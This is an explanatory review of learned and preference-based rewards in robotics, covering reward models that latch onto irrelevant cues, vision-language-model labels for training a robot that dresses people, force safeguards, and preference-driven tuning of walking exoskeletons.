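Once the check has flagged a reward, training more gently only delays the problem. Wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point, at every stage the team measured. Subtracting the score under an instruction naming the upper drawer did not help either, because the difference was higher for wrong-object failures than for successes.

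The fix that worked changes the video. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, renders the eight frames again and gives them to the same Robometer model to score. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its starting position and the middle one still closed. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

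Policies trained on the re-rendered reward did about as well as those trained on true completion. On the Franka arm, they opened the wrong drawer and failed in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the ordinary Robometer policies, though success rates were similar. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the policies no longer built wrong stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset.

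A cruder rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the robot had nudged another drawer that far, and training under the rule cut successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore the exact position of everything in the scene, so it can't correct rewards for practice on a physical robot. It also needs a list of the objects that count as unnamed. Because it erases whatever the robot did to those objects, a policy can knock them about and still succeed without losing reward. This made little difference in the drawer task compared with true completion, which also ignores the other drawers, but a cluttered kitchen would need a separate penalty for disturbing things.

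A classifier is an alternative when outcome labels are available. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator and used its output as the reward. Training their second starting policy with this reward raised its success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

### Irrelevant cues in simulated experiments

Robometer's bias toward one stacking position shows a reward model relying on an irrelevant cue. Researchers had studied this problem in preference learning for several years, but the controlled studies described here all took place in simulation, and only the Franka trials used a physical robot.

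In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task in which a program chose the better of two runs. The models predicted between 93 and 98 per cent of new comparisons correctly, but the policies trained on them did badly. A robot feeding a person succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent when trained on the true reward, and a robot scratching an itch succeeded 1 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent.

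The feeding robot sometimes moved the spoon behind the person's head. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict people's choices from the spoon's position along that line without learning that the spoon should stop at the mouth. If position is measured in centimetres in front of the mouth, a reward equal to minus the position is correctly higher at 2 centimetres than at 10. But the reward is also 15 when the spoon is 15 centimetres behind the mouth, and only 0 when it is at the mouth.

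The feeding robot's failure differs from the drawer case in two ways that affect whether anyone would catch it. Its success was visibly low, while the drawer policy's success rose. Its worst behaviour was also outside the recordings, whereas the drawer policy's wrong action was already present before training, so a check at that stage could find it.

Tien and colleagues also found that noisy labels and missing information made the problem worse. When the feeding robot's reward model had no information about the food, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data lowered performance further, since the penalty was itself a learned score and the policy learned to exploit it.

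A reward model that has trained one policy well may also fail with the next. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models learned alongside one policy and used them to train a new one from scratch. On a simulated running robot, giving the first policy more practice between rounds of labelling made it run better but made the new policy do worse. They suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good running and too little of how to get there from a bad start. In a small two-room task, averaging five reward models prevented the failures by damping false high scores like the "delusions" seen with DeepMind's arm. Robometer and RoboReward are fixed models meant for many policies, so this problem could affect them too.

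Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted misleading cues in six grid-world tasks. In some, the agent carried a glass of water that rippled when the agent moved. The recordings showed agents walking to the goal and stopping, so still water coincided with success, and a reward model could learn to reward standing still anywhere. Their method picks the recordings whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty and sorts them into a single ranking from best to worst. On a task with lava, this raised the average score from 8.7 to 17.7 and made the results much more consistent. Each task had only five runs, so the statistical evidence is modest, and on one of the six tasks every method did poorly.

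More recent work also collects the reason behind a preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. A reward model trained on images ranked 83 per cent of new pairs correctly, but only 17 per cent when the colours were swapped. That is far worse than guessing, so the model had learned to reward red.

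Hwang and colleagues then attached a reason to each label, "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents videos, and training makes the preference depend on how the two videos differ along that direction. With two tasks in the training data, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 71 per cent. With four tasks it reached 96 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons. Some of the gain came from the variety of tasks, since the larger cube was blue in half of the four. In a related test without images, attaching reasons to only a quarter of the labels raised accuracy from 54 to 78 per cent. A program supplied all the reasons, and people may give vaguer ones or leave out what decided their choice.

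## A robot that dresses people

Tien and colleagues studied feeding and scratching robots only in simulation, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have used learned rewards to train a real robot arm that pulls a sleeve onto a person. The robot is a Sawyer, the model that DeepMind used to stack blocks. Each trial starts with the garment already in the gripper. The usual measure of success is the dressed ratio, the fraction of the person's arm length that the sleeve covers.

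Two studies trained the robot's policy on preference labels. In the first, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, produced the labels by comparing pairs of images. In the second, half of the labels came from such a model and half from a rule that the later of two images is better. Neither study used labels from the people being dressed.

### Recordings of a flawed policy

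The first study used recordings from an earlier experiment, *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023). Its policy learned by trial and error in simulation and then dressed 17 people, who held one arm still in each of five poses. Over 425 trials the average dressed ratio was 0.86, but the sleeve reached a marker four fifths of the way up the upper arm in only 57 per cent of trials. The simulated garments stretched more and had less friction than real ones, so real sleeves caught on the arm in ways that had rarely occurred in simulation. The policy also sometimes turned too early at the elbow, or moved the gripper up and down without making progress.

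*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a new policy trained on a fixed set of 485 of these recordings, including failures, without moving the robot. The recordings contained 26,158 steps and no rewards. A formula for measuring progress would have required the exact position of the cloth, which is hard to estimate from a camera, so the team asked GPT-4o to judge the images.

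### What the model got wrong

The labelling method came from *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which had tested it on simulated tasks. The model receives two images and a description of the goal, and writes an analysis of how well each image achieves the goal. It then receives this analysis and answers that the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. Asking for the answer without the analysis led to worse policies on three of four tasks.

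Venkataraman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 4,000 pairs of images and dropped the pairs for which it gave no preference. They fitted a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula. The model takes 3D points from a depth camera, each marked as garment, arm or gripper. They used it to score all 26,158 steps.

Venkataraman and colleagues describe four kinds of labelling error by GPT-4o. Because of the camera angle, it sometimes missed that the robot was still holding the garment and concluded that the person was already dressed. Early in a trial, the cloth had changed too little for GPT-4o to judge progress. It sometimes described a coat hanger that was not there. When two images looked alike, its preferences were noisy, so the team compared only images taken more than a set number of steps apart. That rule helps with the fourth error but not with the first, which could lead to the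 robot being rewarded while the person's arm is still bare.

The team gives no error rate for the labels on the dressing images. In simulation, they reversed some correct labels at random and concluded that the method tolerates 25 per cent of labels being wrong, but this depends on the recordings. On a drawer-opening task with that error rate, success stayed at 99 per cent with recordings of random movement. With recordings from a half-trained policy it was 52 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for training on the true reward. The labels hardly mattered with expert recordings, where the policy still succeeded 92 per cent of the time when three quarters of the labels were wrong.

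*RL-VLM-F* itself warns that a policy may inherit the model's biases, and suggests examining its behaviour before any safety-critical use.

### Implicit Q-learning

The team trained the policy on the scored recordings using implicit Q-learning. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed the method to improve on flawed recordings without estimating the value of unrecorded actions. Q(s, a) estimates the value of action a in situation s, and V(s) is roughly the value of the better actions recorded in that situation.

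The algorithm first fits V to Q with a lopsided squared error. Writing u for Q(s, a) − V(s),

loss for V = τ × u² if u is positive

loss for V = (1 − τ) × u² if u is negative

With τ at 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. With τ closer to 1, the loss penalises an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high, so V rises towards the value of the best recorded action. Suppose the sleeve has reached the elbow in four recordings. In three the robot turned too early, an action with a Q of 0.2, and in one it waited, an action with a Q of 0.8. The average is 0.35. With τ at 0.9, V is 0.65, because 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.65) equals 0.1 × 3 × (0.65 − 0.2).

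The next step updates Q from the reward r and the value of the situation s′ that actually followed in the recording:

loss for Q = (r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. V(s′) is estimated only from recorded actions, so inflated estimates for untried actions can't affect it. The two updates alternate, which spreads the value of a good finish back to the steps that led to it.

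Keeping Q and V separate also reduces the effect of luck. A sideways tug might free a sleeve once because the person happened to straighten their arm. If the lopsided error applied directly to outcomes, that one result would make the tug look good. Q is trained with an ordinary squared error, which averages the good and bad outcomes of the same action, and the lopsided error is used only to compare actions.

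Finally, the policy learns by advantage-weighted regression, which Amin and colleagues compared with RECAP. It imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(k × (Q − V)), where k sets how strongly it favours better actions. In the elbow example, with k at 3, waiting gets a weight of 1.57 and turning early gets 0.26. Waiting made up a quarter of the recorded actions, but it gets 67 per cent of the total weight (1.57 / (1.57 + 3 × 0.26)).

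This suits the dressing recordings because a failed trial often contains a good part. One trial may get the sleeve over the hand neatly but snag at the elbow, while another starts clumsily but gets around the elbow well. Plain imitation copies the faults of both. Implicit Q-learning can combine the good start with the good finish if the two recordings pass through similar situations. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this ability mattered most in simulated mazes where no single recording showed a good route. Like RECAP, though, implicit Q-learning can't learn to free a caught sleeve if no recording shows how.

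### A manikin and a robot arm in the sleeve

In the first study's physical tests, the robot dressed a manikin and a robot arm (a ViperX 300 S) that stood in for a human limb. No people took part. The tests used three garments, with five trials each. The study compared its method with DP3, a diffusion policy that imitated the same recordings.

On the manikin, the new policy and DP3 both reached a dressed ratio of about 0.9. The manikin was an easy test, since the 2023 policy trained in simulation had already dressed one in all 50 trials. On the ViperX arm, the new policy reached 0.83 and DP3 only 0.32. The ViperX forearm pointed away from the body, but DP3 kept moving straight ahead, and the garment often got stuck.

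The gap is large, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's judgements were responsible, because the two policies also differed in network and training algorithm. The team ran Shin and colleagues' control, which gives the same reward at every step, only in simulation. On the drawer task with random recordings, success was 91 per cent with the learned reward and 19 per cent with the constant one. With recordings from a half-trained policy, the figures were 85 and 84 per cent. The dressing recordings came from a fairly competent policy, so they are more like the second case. The team also left the 2023 policy out of the physical tests, so those tests don't measure how much the offline training improved on it.

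### Moving arms

Until then, the wearers had to hold their arms still, which many people who need help with dressing can't do for long. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped that requirement in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*. They again began in simulation, with a policy whose visual input includes only the part of the arm the garment hasn't covered. From more than 8,000 simulated runs, they kept 2,514 that covered at least 70 per cent of the upper arm without turning early at the elbow, and trained a policy to imitate those.

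The team couldn't improve the policy further in simulation because the simulator became unstable when a moving arm pulled on cloth and didn't accurately model the forces between cloth and skin. They therefore ran the policy on eight people, each with three garments and eight arm movements, for 192 trials. The robot recorded 3D points and the force at its wrist. The team then labelled the recordings, trained a reward model and retrained the policy offline with implicit Q-learning. This method used only one batch of real-world trials after simulation training, but the robot still made mistakes while dressing people in those trials.

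The retrained policy also uses the force readings, because the camera can't see an elbow under the cloth. A small network turns each reading into numbers that scale and shift the visual features inside the main network, so the same view can lead to a different movement when the sleeve is pulling hard. In simulated tests with moving arms, the full method covered 64 per cent of the upper arm, compared with 44 per cent for a version retrained without force and 45 per cent for one that imitated the new recordings. Each figure averages 1,680 runs, so the full method's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

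### When later is not better

Hao and colleagues combined 4,000 labels from a vision-language model with 4,000 based on time order. The time-order labels mark the later of two images from the same trial as better. They don't require a person or model to compare the images, and they are usually right in a successful trial because the sleeve keeps moving up the arm.

The rule that the later image is better can be badly wrong in a failed trial. Suppose the sleeve snags after 30 steps and the robot pulls on it until step 80. Those 80 steps give 3,160 pairs of images, and in 1,225 of them (39 per cent) both images come from after the snag. The rule labels the later image in each of these pairs as better, though the sleeve has made no progress and the cloth may be tighter. A reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to score continued pulling as progress.

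The model's labels don't depend on time, so they can correct some of this, while the time-order labels help where the model is noisy. The team compared three mixtures of the two kinds of labels, each totaling 8,000, and tested each resulting policy on three people with three arm movements each.

| Labels | Whole arm covered | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Half model, half time order | 0.87 | 0.73 |
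| Model only | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Time order only | 0.77 | 0.61 |

With nine trials per policy, the mixture's lead over the model's labels alone could easily be chance. The lower score for time order alone fits the explanation above but isn't conclusive either.

An image shows at best indirectly how hard a sleeve is pulling, so the researchers wrote a separate penalty for force. With F for the measured force in newtons,

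force penalty = −[min(1, F / 8)]²

total reward = learned score + 0.1 × force penalty

The penalty stops rising at 8 newtons, which the team chose because 95 per cent of the recorded forces were below it. It is 0.025 at 4 newtons and 0.1 at 8, and a force of 18 newtons gets the same penalty as one of 9. The team also limited the total reward to between −1 and 1, so if the learned score is above 1.1, the limit cancels the penalty. The penalty discourages moderate pulling on average, but preventing a dangerous pull requires another safeguard.

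### Twelve people, 264 trials

The final test involved 12 new people and two new garments, both with long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. Each person wore both garments while making seven kinds of movement, such as waving, using a phone or scratching their head, including one that was improvised. Four of the seven were new since the data collection according to the main text, but three according to the appendix. The new policy ran in 168 trials, and two older ones ran in 48 each.

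One of the older policies was the simulation-trained policy before it was retrained. The other, from *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses a second network to predict the force that each possible movement would cause, and discards movements whose predicted force is above a limit. This had worked well for ten people who kept still, but it is harder to predict the force when the arm may move at any moment. In simulated tests with moving arms, the method covered 37 per cent of the upper arm, compared with 36 per cent without force prediction.

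In the 48 trials with matching garments and movements, the new policy had the highest dressed ratios. People typically agreed that it dressed them successfully, used appropriate force, was comfortable and coped with their movements. The median answers for the older policies lay between neutral and "somewhat agree". The differences were statistically significant on every question except coping with arm movement, the purpose of the project, where the new policy's lead over the simulation-trained one could be due to chance.

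Over all 168 trials, the new policy covered an average of 85 per cent of the whole arm and 74 per cent of the upper arm. Hao and colleagues don't report how often the sleeve reached the shoulder. When people lowered their arm, coverage fell to 60 per cent of the whole arm and 40 per cent of the upper arm. The garment then hid almost the entire arm from the camera, and some people pulled hard enough to drag the gripper down with them. The training recordings probably contained few forces like that, because the garments in them had wide or stretchy sleeves. In another failure, the policy turned inward while the sleeve was still on the forearm and got stuck in front of the person's body.

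A different team reached a similar dressed ratio on moving arms without any reward or preference labels. In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy on 210 demonstrations with still arms, and added a program that tracks the visible part of the arm and shifts the planned movement to follow it. The ratio averaged 0.88 across nine people. The garments and movements differed between the two studies, so the figures don't show which method is better.

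### Force cut-offs and other safeguards

Several safeguards in the 2025 test worked regardless of what the policy had learned. The robot used impedance control, which makes an arm give way like a spring when something pushes against it. A trial ended when the sleeve covered the shoulder, when the person asked to stop, when the force exceeded 18 newtons (about the weight of 1.8 kilograms), after more than ten steps without progress, or after 80 steps in total. The no-progress rule protects most directly against the false lesson in the time-order labels, because it ends a long pull on a snagged sleeve even if the reward model scores the pull highly.

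The force limits in this line of work vary a great deal.

| Study | In the sleeve | Force limit |
|---|---|---|
| *One Policy to Dress Them All* | People holding still | None among the stopping rules |
| *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* | People holding still | Aims for 5.4 N, stops at 15 N |
| Venkataraman and colleagues | Manikin and robot arm | Stops at 7 N |
| Hao and colleagues | People moving | Stops at 18 N |
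| *Dressing in Motion* | People moving | Safety threshold of 120 N |

The manikin therefore had a stricter limit than the people. Hao and colleagues say they based the 18-newton limit on *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, but the limit in that study was 15, and they don't explain the increase. A moving arm in a tight sleeve will produce higher forces, so a limit of 7 might have ended many harmless trials. Hao and colleagues also don't report how many trials ended at the limit or at a person's request, or what forces the 12 people experienced.

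All of these limits apply to the force at the robot, which only approximates the force on the person. The same 10 newtons feels different across a broad sleeve than under a narrow seam caught on an elbow. The Sawyer estimates force from the torques in its joints, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the readings may be noisy. Their policy also chooses a new movement only about once a second, mainly because finding the garment in the camera image is slow. If a person jerks an arm within that second, safety depends on the robot arm's springiness and the cut-off.

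*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) points out that an emergency stop may also harm someone who is halfway into a garment. A stopped robot still holds the cloth, and a person with little strength may be unable to get out of it. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), Rafiq, James and colleagues therefore programmed a different robot to pause above 35 newtons and ask the person what to do. The person can free the sleeve while the arm yields to their hands, let the robot try to free it, or end the attempt. The robot treats forces between 15 and 35 newtons as a possible snag. Rafiq and colleagues based these levels on what was comfortable when an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people posing as stroke patients, and say that the levels need refining for older people and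 real patients.

### Who wore the sleeves

The dressing robot is meant for people with impaired mobility. Hao and colleagues cite a US survey in which 92 per cent of nursing-home residents and people receiving care at home needed help with dressing. The study's 12 participants were between 21 and 39 years old, and the eight who supplied the recordings were between 21 and 29. Hao and colleagues don't mention any mobility impairments among the 12. The arm movements were meant to represent tremors, spasms and shifts in posture, but a healthy person scratching their head can stop as soon as the sleeve pulls, while someone having a spasm can't. Someone with reduced feeling in the arm may not notice the pull in time to ask the robot to stop.

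Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024) report in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* that nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disabilities in question, partly because recruitment and transport are difficult. The sessions are also demanding. Most of the young participants in the 2023 experiment had sore arms after 30 trials, and Hao and colleagues limited their test to 22 because of fatigue. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were younger than the likely users. They expect their force predictions to work for older people after training on data from them, but they had not tested this.

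Such data could include the wearers' own judgements. In the 2025 project, the eight people who supplied the recordings filled in a questionnaire about their experience after every trial, but the reward used none of their answers.

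## Walking exoskeletons tuned by the wearer's choices

Walking exoskeletons are motorised frames strapped to the body, and the wearer's own answers are often the only training data. The wearer tries a setting and says whether it felt better than another, then a program picks the next setting to try. Engineers tune the exoskeleton live this way, but limit the search to settings they have checked or bounded beforehand.

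Comfort is hard to judge from video, which doesn't show how hard a strap presses or whether a push comes too early. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, recorded eight people walking while a hip exoskeleton applied different patterns of assistance. Each person's hip and knee movements stayed almost the same, so an observer would have had little evidence of which patterns they preferred. But the device's sensors showed that, for each participant, the motors worked against the leg's movement less in the patterns that person chose than in those they rejected.

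Energy use is also a poor substitute for the wearer's opinion. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, measured it and found that it did not indicate preferences, because their exoskeleton does the walking without effort from the wearer.

### Gaits checked before anyone walks

That exoskeleton was Atalante, made by Wandercraft. It has 12 motorised joints and walks without crutches. Gaits take too long to compute between trials, so engineers compute many in advance and store them in a gait library.

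Each step has a smooth phase and a sudden one, because the joints' speeds jump when a foot hits the ground. Let Z be the set of positions and speeds at which the joints follow their planned curves, S the set at which a foot lands, and Δ the jump on landing. The computer searches for curves that minimise a cost, often the energy used per distance, subject to

Δ(S ∩ Z) ⊂ Z

If the exoskeleton is following its planned curves when its foot lands, it must still be following them just afterwards. The forward speed of the hip is exempt because it always changes abruptly on impact. If the curves also form a repeating cycle and the motors follow them properly, a theorem guarantees stable walking. Further constraints limit quantities such as step length and foot height.

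The guarantee applies to a mathematical model, which can't predict when a wearer will suddenly lean or stiffen. But the wearer's answers only select the next gait from a library of checked gaits and never change the joint movements directly, so a misunderstood preference leads only to another checked gait.

### One question after each walk

Tucker and colleagues first used their algorithm, CoSpar, to search for the best step length among 15 gaits with steps of 8 to 18 centimetres. Three able-bodied people each did 20 trials and ended each walk when they felt ready to judge it. The team then asked, "Did you like this trial more or less than the last trial?" Wearers compared each gait only with the previous one because people had trouble remembering more than two. They could also ask for a step one or two centimetres longer or shorter, and CoSpar recorded the suggested gait as preferred to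 the one they had just tried.

CoSpar assumes that the wearer has a hidden liking f for each gait and that each judgement contains some random error of typical size σ. The probability that the wearer prefers gait A to gait B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 × σ)]

where Φ converts a difference into a probability using the bell curve. It plays the same part as the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula. With the study's σ of 0.02, a gait that the wearer likes by 0.03 more than another should win 86 per cent of the time.

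Twenty answers can't cover every pair of 15 gaits, so the model also assumes that similar gaits feel similar. The model, a Gaussian process, estimates a score for how much the wearer likes each gait, with an uncertainty, and links the scores of similar gaits. If the study's smoothness setting of 0.03 is in metres, the scores for two step lengths one centimetre apart have a correlation of 0.95 before any answers come in, falling to 0.25 for lengths five centimetres apart. An answer about a 10-centimetre step is therefore strong evidence about an 11-centimetre step but weak evidence about a 15-centimetre one.

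To choose the next gait, CoSpar draws one random set of gait scores that fits the wearer's answers so far and picks the gait with the highest score. Suppose one gait has an estimated score of 0.5 with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.1, and another has 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If the two are independent, the second scores higher in 38 per cent of draws, because the wearer may turn out to like it a lot. If further trials leave its estimate at 0.4 but cut the uncertainty to 0.1, it scores higher in only 24 per cent. CoSpar thus spends fewer trials on gaits that the wearer probably dislikes.

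After the 20 trials, each of the three people walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, middle and lowest, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits as the model had. If they had ranked at random, the chance of all three matching the model would have been 1 in 216, although telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test. One of them repeated the experiment with two settings at once, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the model.

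### Six settings at once

CoSpar's calculations involve every gait in the search, and six settings with ten values each give a million gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) avoided this with LineCoSpar, described in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. At each trial, LineCoSpar draws a random straight line through the space of settings, passing through the gait that currently looks best. It limits its calculations to points on that line and gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. If the line has ten points, the thirtieth trial involves at most 68 candidates.

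Six able-bodied people with no exoskeleton experience tested it on Atalante. The settings were step length, duration, width and height, and the sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis. After an hour of preparation, each person spent about an hour on the trials, starting and stopping every walk themselves. They answered questions about 30 gaits. Then, without telling them that anything had changed, the team had each person compare the gait the model rated best with random ones four times. Four people chose the predicted best gait every time, one chose it three times and one only once.

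That makes 20 choices out of 24, which choosing at random would match less than once in a thousand experiments. But the comparisons were against random gaits, and a gait that the wearer prefers to 83 per cent of the alternatives would win about 20 of 24. The result therefore shows that LineCoSpar usually finds a good gait, but not that it finds the best one.

It is also unclear how directly the advance checks applied here. The predicted best gaits had in-between values, such as a step of 13.6 centimetres with a sideways tilt of 6.41 degrees. Tucker and colleagues don't explain whether the library held a gait for every such combination or whether the device blended neighbouring ones. If it did blend them, the result would need its own check, even if both original gaits were stable.

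### Tuning the push at the hip

Atalante moves the wearer's legs, whereas a lighter hip exoskeleton only adds a push to legs the wearer is already moving. Tuning the hip exoskeleton means setting the strength and timing of that push.

Ramella and colleagues tuned six settings of a five-kilogram device called eWalk: the strength, peak time and rise time of its backward and forward pushes. Their program generated 40 random combinations of these settings. In each of 12 comparisons, the eight healthy participants walked for 20 seconds with one combination, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another. The program then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that scored each combination as a weighted sum of the six settings.

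A weighted sum can only rise or fall as a setting increases, so it can't represent a wearer who likes a middle value best. All eight people ended up with a backward push that peaked near the earliest time allowed. That may be a real preference, since other studies have also found early pushes helpful, but a weighted sum tends to pick extreme values anyway. The team acknowledges that assuming a weighted sum is a limitation.

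Afterwards, the team compared each person's preferred pattern with altered versions. Most people stayed with their original choice, but four of the eight did not when the team changed the rise time. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people notice the build-up less if the peak is right. Twelve answers may also be too few to determine six settings.

A study from August 2026 asked 20 questions about six settings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tested five healthy adults who already knew the device, at three treadmill speeds. Their model of the wearer's liking is much like CoSpar's, but they choose the next settings with a formula instead of a random draw:

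score = estimated liking + √β × uncertainty

The program picks two settings for each comparison, one using a large β and one using a smaller β. The earlier pair of options had estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 and uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3. With β at 2.5, the study's published starting value, their scores are 0.66 and 0.87, so the program picks the less familiar option. With β at 0.09, their scores are 0.53 and 0.49, so it picks the familiar one. So each comparison tends to pair a less familiar setting with one the wearer probably likes. The program also draws 90 per cent of its candidates from the region around settings that have done well.

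Tuning and checking took about 21 minutes per run. Participants preferred the tuned pattern to a random one 90.7 per cent of the time. That fits 136 out of 150 choices, with five people each making five choices per run in two runs at each of three speeds. In most of the other choices, the random pattern was similar to the tuned one.

Liu and colleagues report that the tuned assistance cut energy use by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent compared with walking in the device with its motors off, which they call "unassisted walking". Compared with walking without the device, the reduction was 8.6 to 13.0 per cent on the treadmill and 4.5 per cent outdoors. Only two or three people took part in these tests.

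Wearers can also search for good settings themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 healthy beginners a thumbstick that controlled four timings of a hip exoskeleton. They found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, typically after trying about 30 settings. The timings they chose differed by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride. Energy use was 16.6 per cent lower than with the exoskeleton producing no torque. Moving any one timing by as much as 8 per cent of a stride made no significant difference to energy use, so measuring energy would have revealed little about which timing each person wanted. The choices were not purely about comfort, because the instructions asked for a setting that reduced effort. Most people changed one timing at a time, and some never tried large parts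 of the range. A program that picks the trials could have covered those parts.

### A prosthesis wearer who preferred the starting point

None of these studies compared the tuned setting with the one the search started from. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (2021), a case series on a powered artificial ankle and foot, made that comparison for one participant. The search adjusted the ankle's stiffness and the timing of its push. In each round, the participant tried five settings several times over 11 walks of 23 seconds each, and rated each walk as better or worse than the one before. The algorithm turned these ratings into scores and used the scores to generate the next five settings.

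At the end, the participant could ask for three settings in any order: the tuned one, a generic one based on averages from ankle exoskeletons, and the starting one. The participant preferred the starting one. With only one participant, it is impossible to tell whether the algorithm failed, the answers were too noisy, or the starting point happened to be excellent. If the tuned setting had been compared only with random ones, the search might have looked successful.

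### What an offline version would need

A controller trained entirely on recordings would spare new wearers the search. People watching a recording can't feel what the wearer felt, so the labels would have to come from earlier wearers as they walked. The recordings would need to include forces and joint movements as well as video, and cover enough people that engineers could test the controller on wearers left out of training.

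Some groups have partly avoided trial and error on the device. In a 2023 study, U. H. Lee and colleagues trained a preference model on earlier users of an ankle exoskeleton, then tuned the device for each new person. *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) also used a model trained on earlier data, with an ankle device that measured ankle movement and the pressure under the foot. According to Liu and colleagues, that model estimates which of two settings will work better for the wearer. For prostheses, Ramella and colleagues describe a study that tried to predict a person's preferred ankle stiffness from measurements of how they walk.

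Liu and colleagues argue for starting afresh with each wearer because collecting preferences from many people is expensive, particularly in rehabilitation, and a model trained on some people may not suit others. They compare their 20 rounds for six settings with the 50 rounds for four settings in Lee's study. But the studies used different devices on different joints, and nobody ran both methods on the same people, so the comparison doesn't show that using earlier data is a disadvantage. It does show that a model trained on other wearers still needed a live phase.

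Reusing one person's answers is easier. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, collected answers from nine healthy adults wearing ankle or elbow exoskeletons. The ankle group tried 101 settings at each of three walking speeds. The order of the settings didn't depend on the answers, so the team could later train different models on the same recordings. Their model treats nearby speeds as similar, as CoSpar does with nearby step lengths, so an answer given at one speed also counts partly at nearby speeds.

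With five trials per speed, the model's map of a person's ankle preferences had a correlation of 0.72 with a map based on all of that person's answers at that speed. A separate model for each speed reached 0.64 and would have needed about eight trials to match that. For the elbow, where the conditions were different loads and amounts of prior exercise, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.48. The full maps are also model estimates, so a higher correlation doesn't prove that the model came closer to what people liked. However, the model was also better than the separate models at predicting answers it had not trained on.

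Sharing can also hurt: the shared model was clearly worse than separate ones in simulations where preferences at one condition were unrelated to those at the next. By 20 trials per condition, it also matched the full elbow maps slightly less well than separate models did. Using the method across people would run the same risk, since two wearers may differ more than one wearer does at two speeds. But Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which experienced wearers' data sped up tuning for beginners, so sharing across people may still help.

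### Preferences that change with practice

People are still learning to use the device while they judge it, but most of these models treat all of a wearer's answers as evidence about one fixed preference. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which wearers needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before more training stopped reducing their energy use. Participants in Schäfer's study chose a setting after about five minutes of familiarisation and 11 minutes of tuning. They felt much less in control of their movements with their chosen setting than with the motors producing no torque, scoring 0.49 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team suspects that participants hadn't had time to get used to how the device moved with them.

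Earlier trials may also affect a person's later answers. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong pushes at bad moments put some participants off strong pushes in general. If so, the order of the trials, which the algorithm chooses, influences the final setting. The researchers suggest giving older answers less weight, which would let the model follow a changing preference but leave fewer useful answers from an already short session. Retuning after some weeks of use would be simpler, and reasonable at 11 to 21 minutes a session. None of these studies checked later whether participants still liked the setting they had chosen.

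### Limits during the search

The safeguards that the studies report depend on whether the device controls the whole gait or only adds a push.

| Study | Limits on what the wearer could feel | Other precautions |
|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | Gaits computed in advance to be stable | Wearer ended each walk |
| LineCoSpar | Gaits computed in advance to be stable, with six bounded settings | Wearer started and ended each walk |
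| Ramella and colleagues | Peak torque of 5 to 8 newton-metres, timings within fixed ranges | Short comparisons to avoid fatigue |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Peak torque fixed at 12 newton-metres, minimum and maximum gaps between timings | Torque introduced gradually |
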